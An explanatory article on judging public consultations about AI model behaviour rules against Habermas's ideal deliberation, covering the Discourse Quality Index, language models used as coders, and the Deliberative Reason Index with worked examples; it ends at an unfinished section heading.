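# Measuring how closely public deliberation on AI rules approaches an ideal deliberation

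## The ideal deliberation and the consultations compared with it

Companies that build AI models write rules for how their models should behave, and some have consulted the public about what those rules should say. Broadly, a consultation is any organised process that gathers public views on a rule, even if the participants never talk to each other. Afterwards, a critic, a regulator or the company itself may ask how close the consultation came to a proper deliberation. The usual standard is an imaginary discussion in which everyone the rule affects takes part as an equal, free of pressure and persuaded only by reasons. Philosophers have argued about this ideal deliberation since the 1970s, and political scientists have built instruments that score real discussions against it.

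Behaviour rules are the written principles a developer uses to decide how its AI model should respond. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its set the Model Spec. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, 84 pages long according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and Microsoft published a code of conduct in September 2026. Some of the rules are very specific. In an example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and considers it a violation to dwell first on whether the business is ethical. Many thoughtful people would have chosen differently, but the company decides. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The contributors to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*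 included people outside the company and several Claude models.

### The ideal speech situation

The ideal comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who called it the "ideal speech situation". He starts from the idea that people who argue in earnest accept certain rules by doing so. For example, someone who tries to convince a listener with reasons accepts that the listener may answer back and that making a threat would not count as winning the argument.

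The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* divides these rules into three levels. There are rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself. There are rules for the individual speaker, who must assert only what she believes and must justify it on request, or else explain why she will not. And there are conditions that protect the whole discussion against coercion, repression and inequality. The best-known rules belong to this last level:

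1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may (a) question any assertion, (b) introduce any assertion, and (c) express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using the rights in rules 1 and 2.

Rule 2 is broader than it may seem because part (c) admits wishes and needs as well as claims of fact. Rule 3 covers threats from other people and can naturally be read to cover the fear or deference a speaker already feels when she arrives. Habermas took the list from the philosopher Robert Alexy and never offered a complete one. He identified such rules by asking whether a speaker could deny them without undercutting her own act of speaking. Someone who says "It is raining, but I don't believe it" undercuts herself in a similar way.

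In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) gives a later, shorter statement of the four most important features of argument: nobody with a relevant contribution is left out, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no coercion sways their answers. The first two ensure that only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can decide the outcome, and the last two ensure that nothing except reasons can decide it. A discussion can fail on either count alone. For example, honest, uncoerced participants will still reach a lopsided conclusion if half of the people affected are excluded.

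The ideal speech situation began as part of an account of truth. In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, the philosopher Estlund (2006) describes a closely related ideal for decisions about what to do. Roughly, all affected people, or proxies for them, have an equal say, and neither prejudice nor differences in wealth, power or honesty distort the result. Proxies matter for AI rules because the people a popular chatbot affects include young children and people who have never used it, and somebody would have to speak for many of them.

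This ideal restricts people as well as freeing them. Estlund borrows an example from Alexander Meiklejohn, a theorist of free speech, who described the traditional New England town meeting. Its rules forbid talking out of turn, wandering far off the topic and disobeying the moderator, but anyone may express any view on the matter at hand. A facilitator can therefore cut people off after three minutes without moving a consultation away from the ideal, as long as she applies the limit to every side.

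### Why anyone would compare a real process with it

One reason is legitimacy. Habermas's discourse principle, usually labelled (D), holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse. Under a second principle, (U), they would be agreeing to the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if everyone followed the norm. Habermas means that the reasons have persuaded each participant, and he explicitly excludes a bargain that each accepts for her own advantage.

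The word "could" makes this a hypothetical test, but Habermas also insists that no philosopher can credibly claim to know what an ideal discussion would conclude without an actual discussion. Real discussions always fall short of the ideal. On Estlund's reading of Habermas, the larger the shortfall, the weaker the conclusion's moral authority, because more of the conclusion then depends on the philosopher's own point of view. This is a reason to measure the shortfall. A company that writes behaviour rules on the public's behalf is in much the same position as the philosopher. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who reviewed Claude's constitution, made a related point at an event that the Harvard Gazette covered. He said Anthropic has been open that its document is not a constitution in the lawyer's sense of one "flowing from the governed".

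The other reason is that such a discussion ought to produce good answers. Estlund treats the ideal mainly as a device for getting decisions right. It brings together people who see different things, puts a wide range of arguments before everyone, and keeps status and money from skewing the outcome, which then tends to follow the weight of the reasons. This argument works whether the right answer exists independently of the discussion or the discussion creates it. It also gives a developer with no interest in democratic theory a reason to care, since a rule that nobody outside the company has challenged may be a bad rule.

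The two reasons can support different processes. A small panel of specialists in addiction medicine might well write a better rule about tobacco than a random sample of citizens, but most citizens would have had no part in writing it.

### Six dimensions

A process can be near the ideal in some respects and far from it in others, so it helps to assess each of these dimensions separately. Inclusion, equal voice, reason-giving and freedom from pressure come more or less directly from Habermas's four features, with sincerity counted under reason-giving. (Sincerity is hard to score separately because an observer hears what people say but has to guess what they believe.) Information follows from (U), since nobody can accept the foreseeable consequences of a rule without some idea of what they are. The last dimension is influence on the rules. Habermas describes the people who agree to a norm as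 understanding themselves to be its authors, and people whose comments are ignored did not help write the rules.

Inclusion concerns who takes part, directly or by proxy. Anthropic had more than a dozen outside reviewers for Claude's constitution, including two Harvard law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official. For an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people who reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, according to *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*, a news item written with AI assistance. A thousand participants is plainly better than a dozen, but a headcount doesn't show which kinds of people were missing.

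Equal voice concerns how much each person can say and how much it counts. An OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec and propose a change through the company's internal process. A member of the public who wants the same change can fill in a feedback form or publish a criticism and hope somebody at OpenAI reads it.

With the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI invited the public to comment on the document's values and proposed trade-offs, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported. A reply that only calls a rule too strict amounts to one more vote. Reason-giving requires more, such as describing which users the rule would hurt, so that others can dispute the reason if the process gives them somewhere to do so.

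Ordinary participants in a consultation would probably need more background information to judge Claude's constitution than to judge OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic wrote the constitution with Claude as the primary reader and preferred precision to accessibility. OpenAI describes the Model Spec's main audience as human and illustrates its principles with short examples of good and bad replies.

The feedback form does rather well on freedom from pressure. People can fill it in alone, so no confident speaker can talk over them or make them feel foolish for disagreeing. But the form achieves this by removing the discussion, so it does much worse on another dimension of the ideal.

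If OpenAI's account is accurate, the public has influenced its Model Spec, but only in an advisory role. OpenAI stated in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it had based that update partly on external feedback, and it has since claimed that many changes to the document came from the public. However, OpenAI drafts the text, sets the limits and approves each version itself.

### Four common formats

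In an individual survey, respondents answer the same questions separately, and their answers are counted. They do not have to learn anything beforehand, and they never meet.

On online voting platforms, the best known of which is Polis, participants write short statements and vote on those written by others. Software then groups the participants by how they voted and searches for statements that several groups support.

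A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them briefing materials, has them discuss the issues in small groups, and then surveys them again. The second survey measures what participants think after learning and talking, and they don't have to agree.

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to reflect a population. It often meets over several days or weekends to learn about and discuss an issue. The members then make recommendations, usually by voting on texts they have helped to write.

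None of these formats is closest to the ideal on every dimension. A survey can reach tens of thousands of people and count each of them once, but they exchange almost no reasons. Members of an assembly exchange many reasons, but there are perhaps a hundred of them, and some will be more fluent and more comfortable in meetings than others. A voting platform falls between the two, because participants see each other's statements but their votes don't explain why they disagree. No format's design guarantees influence. Unless a developer has committed itself beforehand, it can ignore an assembly's recommendations as easily as a survey's percentages.

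### Three senses of "close"

So far, "close to the ideal" has meant having similar features, such as the right people in the room and equal speaking time. A process can also be close because it reaches the result that the ideal deliberation would have reached, or close in value because it delivers nearly as much of what makes the ideal worth caring about, such as legitimacy or good decisions.

The tobacco rule shows how a deliberation can have features very like the ideal's, with one serious defect, and still reach the wrong result. Suppose an ideal deliberation would have decided that the model should write the business plan and add one sentence about the health effects of smoking. Suppose also that a hundred people drawn by lot meet to decide the same question. They speak in turn, listen politely and give reasons for everything, but a tobacco company has paid for most of the research in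 their briefing packs, and they vote to leave the sentence out.

Another meeting uses the same briefing packs, but the organiser gives a group of lung patients twice as much time as anyone else, and they use it to make an angry, emotional appeal. The participants vote to include the sentence. This meeting is further from the ideal because it has unequal speaking time as well as slanted information, yet it reaches the same result as the ideal deliberation.

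A single employee could also have written that sentence without asking anybody. The result would again be the same as the ideal's, but if part of the point of deliberation is that the people affected have a say, most of the value would be lost. Conversely, a fair and well-informed meeting might decide that the model should ask whether the user wants a section on health regulation. That rule differs from the ideal's result, but it might be almost as good, and the people who have to live with it might have just as much reason to accept it.

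Each sense of closeness underlies a different view. The mirroring view relies on closeness in features. Estlund's main example of this view is the philosopher Joshua Cohen's call for institutions to mirror the ideal procedure as far as possible. Estlund himself wants closeness in results from political argument outside formal institutions. When power has already distorted a debate, he would allow some counter-pressure, in the hope that the debate will tend towards the conclusions an undistorted one would have reached. Second-best reasoning is about closeness in value. On this reasoning, when some condition of the ideal cannot be met, the best available option may depart from the ideal in other ways as well.

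The three kinds of closeness also differ in how they can be checked. Judging closeness in value requires deciding what the consultation was for, and a company that wants workable rules may decide this differently from a citizen who wants a say. Habermas's own warning applies to closeness in results, since nobody has a record of the ideal deliberation to compare with. People who care about results therefore often use features as indirect evidence, reasoning that a discussion which closely resembles the ideal will probably reach similar conclusions. The tobacco meetings show how that inference can fail. Closeness in features is easier to check, because an observer can see who attended, time the speeches and read the transcript, and most attempts at measurement have begun with features.

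## Scoring discussion by its resemblance to the ideal

### The case for mirroring

*Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen 1989) describes an ideal deliberative procedure and, in a sentence Estlund quotes, calls it a model that institutions "should mirror, so far as possible". This mirroring view lets the designer of a consultation work from what she knows about the many ways a meeting can go wrong, even though she rarely knows what an ideal deliberation would conclude about the rule in question.

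Each condition of the ideal removes a known distortion. A meeting that leaves out tenants will probably miss facts about what tenants need. An employee may keep an awkward objection to himself if his manager is in the room. A designer can fix either fault without knowing the right answer, and the fix seems unlikely to make the answer worse. Every step towards the ideal should therefore help, even if no discussion ever reaches it.

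Even Estlund, who rejects mirroring for political life at large, offers some support for this. He agrees that each restriction in the ideal guards against a real danger, such as an idea gaining influence because its advocate is powerful or plays to racial prejudice. He also accepts mirroring for formal political deliberation. A citizens' assembly has a chair, an agenda and a vote, so it is more like a legislature's meetings than a newspaper or a street protest.

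The view also fits the idea that legitimacy comes in degrees. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes Cohen as writing that institutions are legitimate in citizens' eyes to the extent that they provide a "framework for free public deliberation". If the same standard applies to a company that writes behaviour rules, the company gains a little legitimacy each time it removes an obstacle to discussion. But Cohen does not expect good conduct in meetings to make up for inequality outside them. The Crooked Timber blog post *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) interprets him as wanting deliberation to build on a change in power relations rather than replace one.

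Scoring a discussion by its resemblance to the ideal assumes that removing one distortion helps even while others remain, which Estlund disputes. If the assumption holds, the score also measures how good the discussion is.

### The Discourse Quality Index

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) presents the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which is meant to show how far a particular debate is from the ideal speech situation. The paper describes this ideal as the end of a continuum that real debates will most likely never reach. Earlier researchers had coded German newspaper articles about abortion and mediation meetings about an incinerator, but they had not tested whether two coders would reach the same results.

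A coder works through a transcript one speech at a time. Each time someone speaks counts as a separate speech, even if it is an interruption. In each speech, the coder looks for a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not decide. Clarifying questions and stray remarks contain no demand, so the coder does not code them. The index focuses on demands because they state what ought to happen, and Habermas's theory is about how people justify such statements to each other.

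Each speech that contains a demand receives codes in seven categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker says an interruption disturbs her, or a formal decision cuts her off. 1: she can speak normally. |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason. 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only illustrations. 2: one complete justification. 3: two or more complete justifications. |
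| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of particular groups. 1: neutral. 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number. 2b: appeals to helping the least advantaged. |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: only negative statements. 1: nothing openly positive or negative. 2: at least one positive statement. |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes. |
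| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them. 1: mentions them but runs them down. 2: mentions them neutrally. 3: values them. |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position. 1: offers a compromise that belongs on another agenda. 2: offers a compromise that fits the current one. |

A speech can receive several codes for content, because speakers often mention both a group and the common good. Coders don't score respect for demands when only one demand is on the agenda and the speaker supports it. They don't score respect for counterarguments when nobody has raised any and the speaker doesn't anticipate any.

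The participation category comes from Habermas's rule that everyone may speak and that no coercion may stop them. The level of justification comes from his requirement that speakers support their claims with reasons others can examine. The content category reflects the principle that a norm must be acceptable to everyone it affects. A speaker may argue from self-interest but must show that it is compatible with the common good. Steenbergen and colleagues added a version of the common good that concerns the least advantaged, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls.

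The three kinds of respect represent the empathy and solidarity that Habermas thinks participants need. A group can hardly weigh alternatives if its members ignore the arguments against their own positions. Constructive politics comes from Cohen's claim that ideal deliberation aims at a consensus based on reasons. Because Steenbergen and colleagues treat consensus as an aim rather than a requirement, a speaker earns the top code for proposing a compromise even if everyone rejects it.

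The index has no category for sincerity, although Habermas requires it, because Steenbergen and colleagues expected coders' guesses about it to introduce large and possibly systematic errors. Habermas still approved of the index, writing that it captures "essential features of proper deliberation" (quoted in Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010, *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy*).

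### Coding one speech

Suppose a citizens' assembly is discussing a draft rule under which an AI model must refuse to write replies to eviction notices. An earlier speaker, Daniel, supported the rule because the model might get the law wrong. Another member then says:

> I don't think the model should refuse. Tenants often have only a few days to reply, and they can't get a lawyer in time. If the model won't help, they'll miss the deadline and lose a case they could have won. The tenants I know work hard and look after their homes. Daniel is right that it might get the law wrong. So it should draft the letter, but tell people to check the deadline with an advice centre.

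The speech contains a demand, so the coder can score it. It gets a 1 for participation because nobody interrupts. It gets a 2 for level of justification because the speaker fully connects her reason to her demand. She says that refusing would lead tenants to miss the deadline, and that they would then lose a case they could have won. To get a 3, she would need a second complete justification, perhaps about the cost to the courts.

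The content of her justification is harder to code. She argues from the interests of tenants, which calls for a 0. But under the coding instructions, a reference to a group that is clearly among the least advantaged also counts as an appeal to the common good. One coder might decide that people facing eviction qualify and add a 2b, while another might decide that tenants are too varied a group.

The remaining categories are easier to score. The remark about hard-working tenants is openly positive, so it gets a 2 for respect for groups. She opposes Daniel's demand without praising or insulting it, so she gets a 1 for respect for demands. She gets a 3 for counterarguments because she says his worry is justified, and a 2 for constructive politics because her compromise fits the rule under discussion.

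A lobbyist for a company that sells eviction letters could read out the same words and receive the same codes. He could also learn from the coding manual that a single positive remark about an opponent's argument earns the top score of 3, even if negative remarks accompany it.

### How far two coders agree

Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues from 27 February 1998. The debate lasted about five hours and contained 56 speeches with a demand. Two of the index's four authors coded all 56 separately before comparing notes. Each made 504 judgments, and they agreed on 461, or 91.5%.

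That figure somewhat overstates how reliable the coding was. Every speech received the same code for participation, for mentioning group interests and for constructive politics (nobody offered a compromise), so the coders had almost nothing to disagree about in a third of the judgments. They agreed on 293 of the other 336, or about 87%.

Two coders will also agree sometimes by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen and not from the philosopher:

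kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. For level of justification, the observed agreement was 73.2% and kappa was 0.615, which implies chance agreement of roughly 30%. Kappa was 0.746 for respect for groups and 0.844 for respect for demands. It was only 0.559 for respect for counterarguments, even though the raw agreement of 89.3% was the same as for demands. Most speeches had no counterarguments to respond to, and two coders who both usually answer "not applicable" will often match by chance. Both coders thought the category applied in only five speeches.

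These are good results for a difficult task, but they come from one debate and from coders who designed the instrument. It is less clear whether other people can use it equally well. A review of 67 studies and 123 indicators, cited in Liu's 2026 thesis, found low criterion validity in many measures of this type, meaning their scores did not match an independent standard well.

According to Bächtiger and Lindell, researchers have not set threshold values for high and low quality, even for reliable codes, and the political theorist John Dryzek found DQI scores hard to interpret for this reason. Bächtiger and Lindell propose using a best-practice case as a benchmark for other discussions. This allows comparisons between meetings but doesn't measure the distance to the ideal, because the codes only rank speeches. Nobody has shown that the step from no reason to a weak one is the same size as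 the step from one complete justification to two.

### An educated manner of speaking

The woman in the invented assembly argued in the way the index favours. Another member might have made her point like this:

> My neighbour got her notice on a Thursday. She rang four solicitors and nobody called back. By Tuesday she'd missed the deadline, and now her kids are sleeping at my place. Don't let it turn people like her away.

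The others may learn at least as much from the neighbour's story as from the first speech. But a conclusion supported only by illustrations gets a 1 for level of justification, so the story scores below the tidier argument. The manual allows an unstated link between reason and demand to count as complete if everyone present would plainly understand it, so a generous coder might give the story a 2.

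The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected to the ideal itself. As Bächtiger and colleagues report their argument, a focus on calm, rational discussion suits a privileged few, and many disadvantaged people don't speak that way. Both want deliberation to include testimony, storytelling and rhetoric. Young added that a measured tone can be a way of exercising power, since many academics are skilled at a controlled style that "commands authority". If she is right, the DQI may count some domination as good deliberation. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the DQI also has no code for humour, even though a joke can open up a debate.

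Researchers later revised the index to code storytelling separately, record whether speakers took up what others had said, and allow for kinds of discourse other than formal argument. These changes matter more for citizens' meetings than for parliaments, where most speakers have years of practice in formal debate. There are also separate instruments for citizens' meetings. *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, for example, presents a scheme built for face-to-face and online groups.

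Bächtiger and colleagues reply that the concept of deliberation can be stretched too far. If every kind of communication counts, so do manipulation and subtle coercion, which the ideal was supposed to exclude. They propose dividing a debate into shorter sequences. Stories and emotional appeals might prompt people to think again in one sequence, and participants might weigh reasons in another. A debate with some rational discourse in at least one sequence could be "good enough".

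For the eviction rule, tenants might spend the morning describing what happened to them, and the assembly might spend the afternoon comparing possible rules. This seems a sensible way to run a meeting, and it removes the pressure on every speaker to sound like a lawyer. But it only partly answers Sanders and Young, because stories still count mainly for what they contribute to the later argument, and the people who argue well will probably have more say in the afternoon.

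### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow. Most DQI studies cover no more than a few thousand speeches, while a large online consultation can produce tens of thousands of comments. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether AI models could do some of the coding.

Liu took 200 passages from House of Commons debates on public safety, each 20 to 200 words long and by one speaker on one topic. Two trained coders, Liu (who had written the codebook) and a collaborator, independently coded every passage. Four models then coded the same passages: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model scored every passage five times in each category, writing an explanation before each score. Liu took the median of the five scores and then the median across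 the four models.

The thesis covers only level of justification, respect for groups and counterarguments. Liu dropped participation because the chair controls who speaks in the Commons, so measuring it reveals little about an individual speech. Liu also dropped constructive politics because speakers in adversarial debates almost never offer compromises, and content of justification because theorists disagree about whether an appeal to the common good should outrank an appeal to a group's interests. These decisions are reasonable, but the resulting scores cover less of Habermas's ideal than the original index did.

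Liu had planned to report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. But kappa can be very low when most speeches fall into one category, even if the coders usually agree. Liu therefore made Gwet's AC1 the main measure, since it also corrects for chance agreement but stays stable when one category dominates. The table gives AC1 first and weighted kappa in brackets.

| Category | Liu and second coder | Models and Liu | Models and second coder |
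|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.57) |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.93 (0.40) |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.17) |

To decide whether the models could replace a person, Liu compared how closely the models agreed with Liu to how closely the two humans agreed with each other. The models would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AC1 stayed between −0.10 and 0.10. They passed in all three categories, with differences of −0.04, −0.05 and 0.00.

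Passing the test can mean little, as the result for counterarguments shows. The two human coders read the scale quite differently. Liu gave the top code to 47.5% of the passages, for any real engagement with an opposing position, while the second coder reserved it for explicit rebuttals and gave it to 1%. The models mostly agreed with the second coder, and in a third of the passages their score was at the opposite end of the scale from Liu's. They passed because they agreed with Liu as poorly as the second coder had. Their agreement with the second coder was 0.28 above the human baseline, and Liu's rule treats too much agreement, as well as too little, as a failure. Liu blames the wording of the top code, not the models, and recommends that researchers have a person check these scores or leave them out.

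Liu concludes that the models could code the other two categories alone, but the kappa values are a reason for caution. About 90% of passages received the middle code for respect for groups, so two coders could agree on most passages while barely distinguishing between them. An uneven spread of codes cannot fully explain the low kappa for justification, because the models and the second coder reached 0.57 on the same passages. It seems more likely that the two human coders disagreed about which justifications were good. The designers of the DQI reached a kappa of 0.615 for justification in the 1998 debate, although the speeches and codebooks differ too much for a close comparison.

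Encouragingly, agreement with Liu was no lower on speeches from 2025 than on older ones, which the models are more likely to have seen in training. But all the passages came from British politicians talking about public safety. Liu says researchers would need to validate the method separately for discussions among citizens, which most consultations on AI rules would require.

A slightly earlier experiment, reported by Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, did use citizens' discussions. The transcripts came from a Stanford platform where groups of about 5 to 12 people talk by video, in turns of up to 45 seconds, while software manages the queue. Eight research assistants and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 30 statements from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the speaker supported the point with examples or anecdotes,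 introduced something new, built on earlier statements, and raised points likely to improve the discussion that followed. The story about the neighbour would score well on the first criterion.

GPT-4 came closer to the average of the other human raters than a single human rater did. Pairs of people did better than GPT-4 on justification, and groups of three did better on all four criteria. The sample was only thirty statements, and matching the average rating of research assistants is not the same as measuring closeness to an ideal deliberation. But an organiser who can afford only one human rater would apparently have done no worse with GPT-4, and newer models have long since overtaken it.

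Gelauff and colleagues then used the ratings to assess a message that the platform could show to encourage people to speak after they had been silent for three minutes. The message raised the chance that they would ask for a turn in the next 30 seconds by 65%, and the statements that followed were rated about as highly as the rest. An organiser can use such a result to give participants a more equal voice without worrying much that the discussion will get worse.

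Other attempts suggest that a model's performance depends heavily on what it judges. Liu cites a study by Dunivin in which GPT-4 matched human coders on only three of nine codes for social and historical content. Liu also describes AQuA, a system that Behrendt and colleagues trained on German online comments. AQuA rates each comment on 20 indicators and combines the ratings into one score. Liu kept the categories separate because a combined score hides where the differences are.

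### What a transcript leaves out

Coders can score only the people who spoke, so the scores don't reflect people who were absent or who attended without speaking. An assembly with no tenants could score highly on respect towards tenants. In the Commons debate, all 56 speeches received full marks for participation because no speaker complained of an interruption. Steenbergen and colleagues point out that members of parliament face few barriers to speaking, while elsewhere some citizens cannot take part at all, and that the index would need extra codes to capture this.

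It is equally hard to tell from DQI scores who set the agenda. Bächtiger and colleagues list the principles that Habermas took from Cohen, which include the right to question the assigned topic and the right to challenge the rules of the discussion. Under the DQI, a speaker who questions the topic can score a point lower. Suppose a member of the eviction assembly suggests, as a compromise, that the AI company pay for more advice centres. If the organiser has restricted the agenda to the model's behaviour, the member gets a 1 for constructive politics. She would have got a 2 for suggesting a warning at the end of the letter.

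The Stanford platform raises a similar problem. Some of its transcripts came from an event with Meta about bullying and harassment in virtual reality, where participants discussed prepared proposals with prepared arguments for and against. Later in each session, they proposed their own questions for a panel of experts. Gelauff and colleagues removed that part before rating the statements, so their scores don't cover the part of the session where participants had the most control over the topic.

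Scores based on a transcript also don't measure whether the assembly influenced the developer. Every speech would get the same codes whether the developer adopted the assembly's eviction rule the next day or never read it. Judging influence requires comparing the recommendations with the rules the developer publishes afterwards.

A coder also cannot tell whether anyone listened. In *Scaling Up Good Listening*, Grancea and Ţuţui (2025) use the political theorist Mary Scudder's term "uptake" to mean giving due consideration to what others say. They adapt her scale of listening, which starts with taking in what someone says, moves to responding with questions and honest assessments, and ends with being willing to revise one's own ideas. Each level requires the one below it. They use the scale to assess whether a platform gives participants the means and incentives to listen, which is easier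 to establish than whether participants do listen.

The woman who said that Daniel was right may never have thought about his point again, while another member may have changed her mind about the rule without speaking during the discussion. Speech scores would favour the first woman and leave out the second. To find out what either of them thought, researchers have to ask them, as they do with surveys such as the Deliberative Reason Index.

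## Judging deliberation by its effect on participants' reasoning

If the point of exchanging reasons is to let them decide the outcome, a meeting achieves very little when its members politely justify every claim but leave with the same opinions. A transcript cannot show whether participants changed their minds, including those who only listened.

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) criticise the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) for missing whether participants weigh the relevant considerations. They are also answering political scientists who doubt that ordinary citizens can deliberate at all. These sceptics think most people choose a conclusion first and then look for reasons to support it. Someone who does this well will give articulate, fully justified speeches, so such speeches are weak evidence against the sceptics. Niemeyer and colleagues prefer a theory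 from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who agree that people reason badly alone but think they reason better in groups, where others can correct their biases. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare what people think before and after a discussion.

Some evidence suggests that good discussion does not always improve reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites research on human groups in which respectful, well-run discussions failed to improve participants' reasoning. Flechtner also reports on 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The agents' discussions were about as good as people's, but their reasoning as a group improved only slightly and only on some topics.

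### From survey answers to an index

Niemeyer and colleagues measure reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). They look for agreement about which considerations matter and how those considerations bear on the options, but they don't expect a good discussion to end in consensus on the options themselves. In a group with this kind of shared understanding, two people should disagree about what to do roughly as much as they differ in how they see the issue.

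The researchers collect about 20 to 40 statements, called "considerations", from the public debate. These can be claims of fact, values, personal experiences or attitudes such as distrust of large companies. Each participant privately arranges the statements from "most disagree" to "most agree" and then ranks a shorter list of options, usually fewer than ten. Participants repeat both tasks after the discussion.

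For every possible pair of participants, the researchers calculate two Spearman correlations, one for the statements and one for the options. A Spearman correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. The index depends on the gap between the two correlations, and Flechtner gives the formula in a compact form:

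DRI = 1 − (2 / m) × Σ |c − p|

Here m is the number of pairs, c is a pair's correlation on considerations, p is the same pair's correlation on preferences among the options, and Σ adds up the gaps for all pairs. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a positive gap in one pair cannot cancel a negative gap in another. A DRI of 1 means the two correlations match for every pair. Random answers give a score near 0, and most real groups score between 0 and 1.

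Suppose Amina, Ben and Chloe are discussing a rule on political persuasion by chatbots. Each ranks five statements, giving 5 to the one they agree with most.

| Statement | Amina | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots reach so many people that they could swing an election | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adults can judge political arguments for themselves | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Small campaigns need cheap help with making their case | 1 | 1 | 3 |
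| Users can't tell when a chatbot is steering them | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A company shouldn't decide which political arguments people hear | 3 | 3 | 5 |

They also rank four options, with 1 for their favourite. During the discussion, Ben realises that someone who asks for a one-sided argument may not notice how the chatbot has slanted it, which is the danger that worries him most. He swaps his second and third choices, and nobody changes any other answer.

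| The chatbot should ... | Amina | Ben before | Ben after | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse to argue for any political position | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| argue for a position on request, but add the other side's case | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| argue for a position on request | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| adopt whatever political leaning the user chooses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The correlations for the three pairs are as follows.

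| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina and Ben | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Amina and Chloe | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Before the discussion, the gaps add up to 1.8, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 1.8 = −0.2. Afterwards they add up to 0.8, and the DRI is about 0.47. Most of the improvement comes from Ben and Chloe, who had wanted similar rules despite seeing the issue very differently.

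Everyone has the same favourite as before, so a vote would have the same result. The average correlation on options fell from 0.20 to 0.13. The index rose because the remaining disagreements about the rule now match disagreements about the issue more closely.

Researchers can also calculate a DRI for each person from the pairs that include them. Chloe's rises from −0.3 to 0.3, although she didn't change any of her answers. An individual score therefore describes how a person's answers fit with everyone else's, and a low score does not show that the person reasons badly.

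### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums in Western countries, 17 of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The biggest improvement was in a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, whose DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Its 12 members spent four days discussing a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest. Their statements included "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree", and their options ranged from paving the road to closing it. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the low starting score on misleading claims by environmental and development interests, which had polarised people who agreed about much of what mattered.

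The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose in 16 of the 19 forums and fell in three, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant at the 5% level. In a regression covering all 19 forums, participants' individual scores were 0.113 higher after deliberation than before. Age, gender and education made little difference.

The design of the forum seemed to matter more, especially what Niemeyer and colleagues call group building. They rated it from 1, where participants barely met before receiving information, to 5, where participants wrote their own rules for the discussion and did mindfulness exercises. Each extra level was associated with a DRI about 0.08 higher, and the benefit was clearest on complex issues. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

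Expecting to influence policy made no difference overall, but on the most complex issues it was associated with lower scores. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that participants with real power start to campaign for their preferred option instead of weighing the others. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Niemeyer lists the importance of influence among the common assumptions that the DRI results challenge. This could make it harder for a consultation to come close to the ideal on every dimension, since influence on the rules is one of them.

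The regressions on forum design used only 16 forums, which is a small number for separating the effects of group building, complexity, duration and influence. Only 387 of the 722 participants supplied usable surveys, and in one forum only 41 of 165 did. If people who found the discussion confusing were less likely to finish the second survey, the improvement would look larger than it was.

Only two of the studies had a control group that answered both surveys without deliberating. In the other forums, the effect of discussion is hard to separate from that of reading the briefing or answering the same questions twice. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the DRI somewhat, but estimate that deliberation has at least as strong an effect.

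### Making the rules or hearing them

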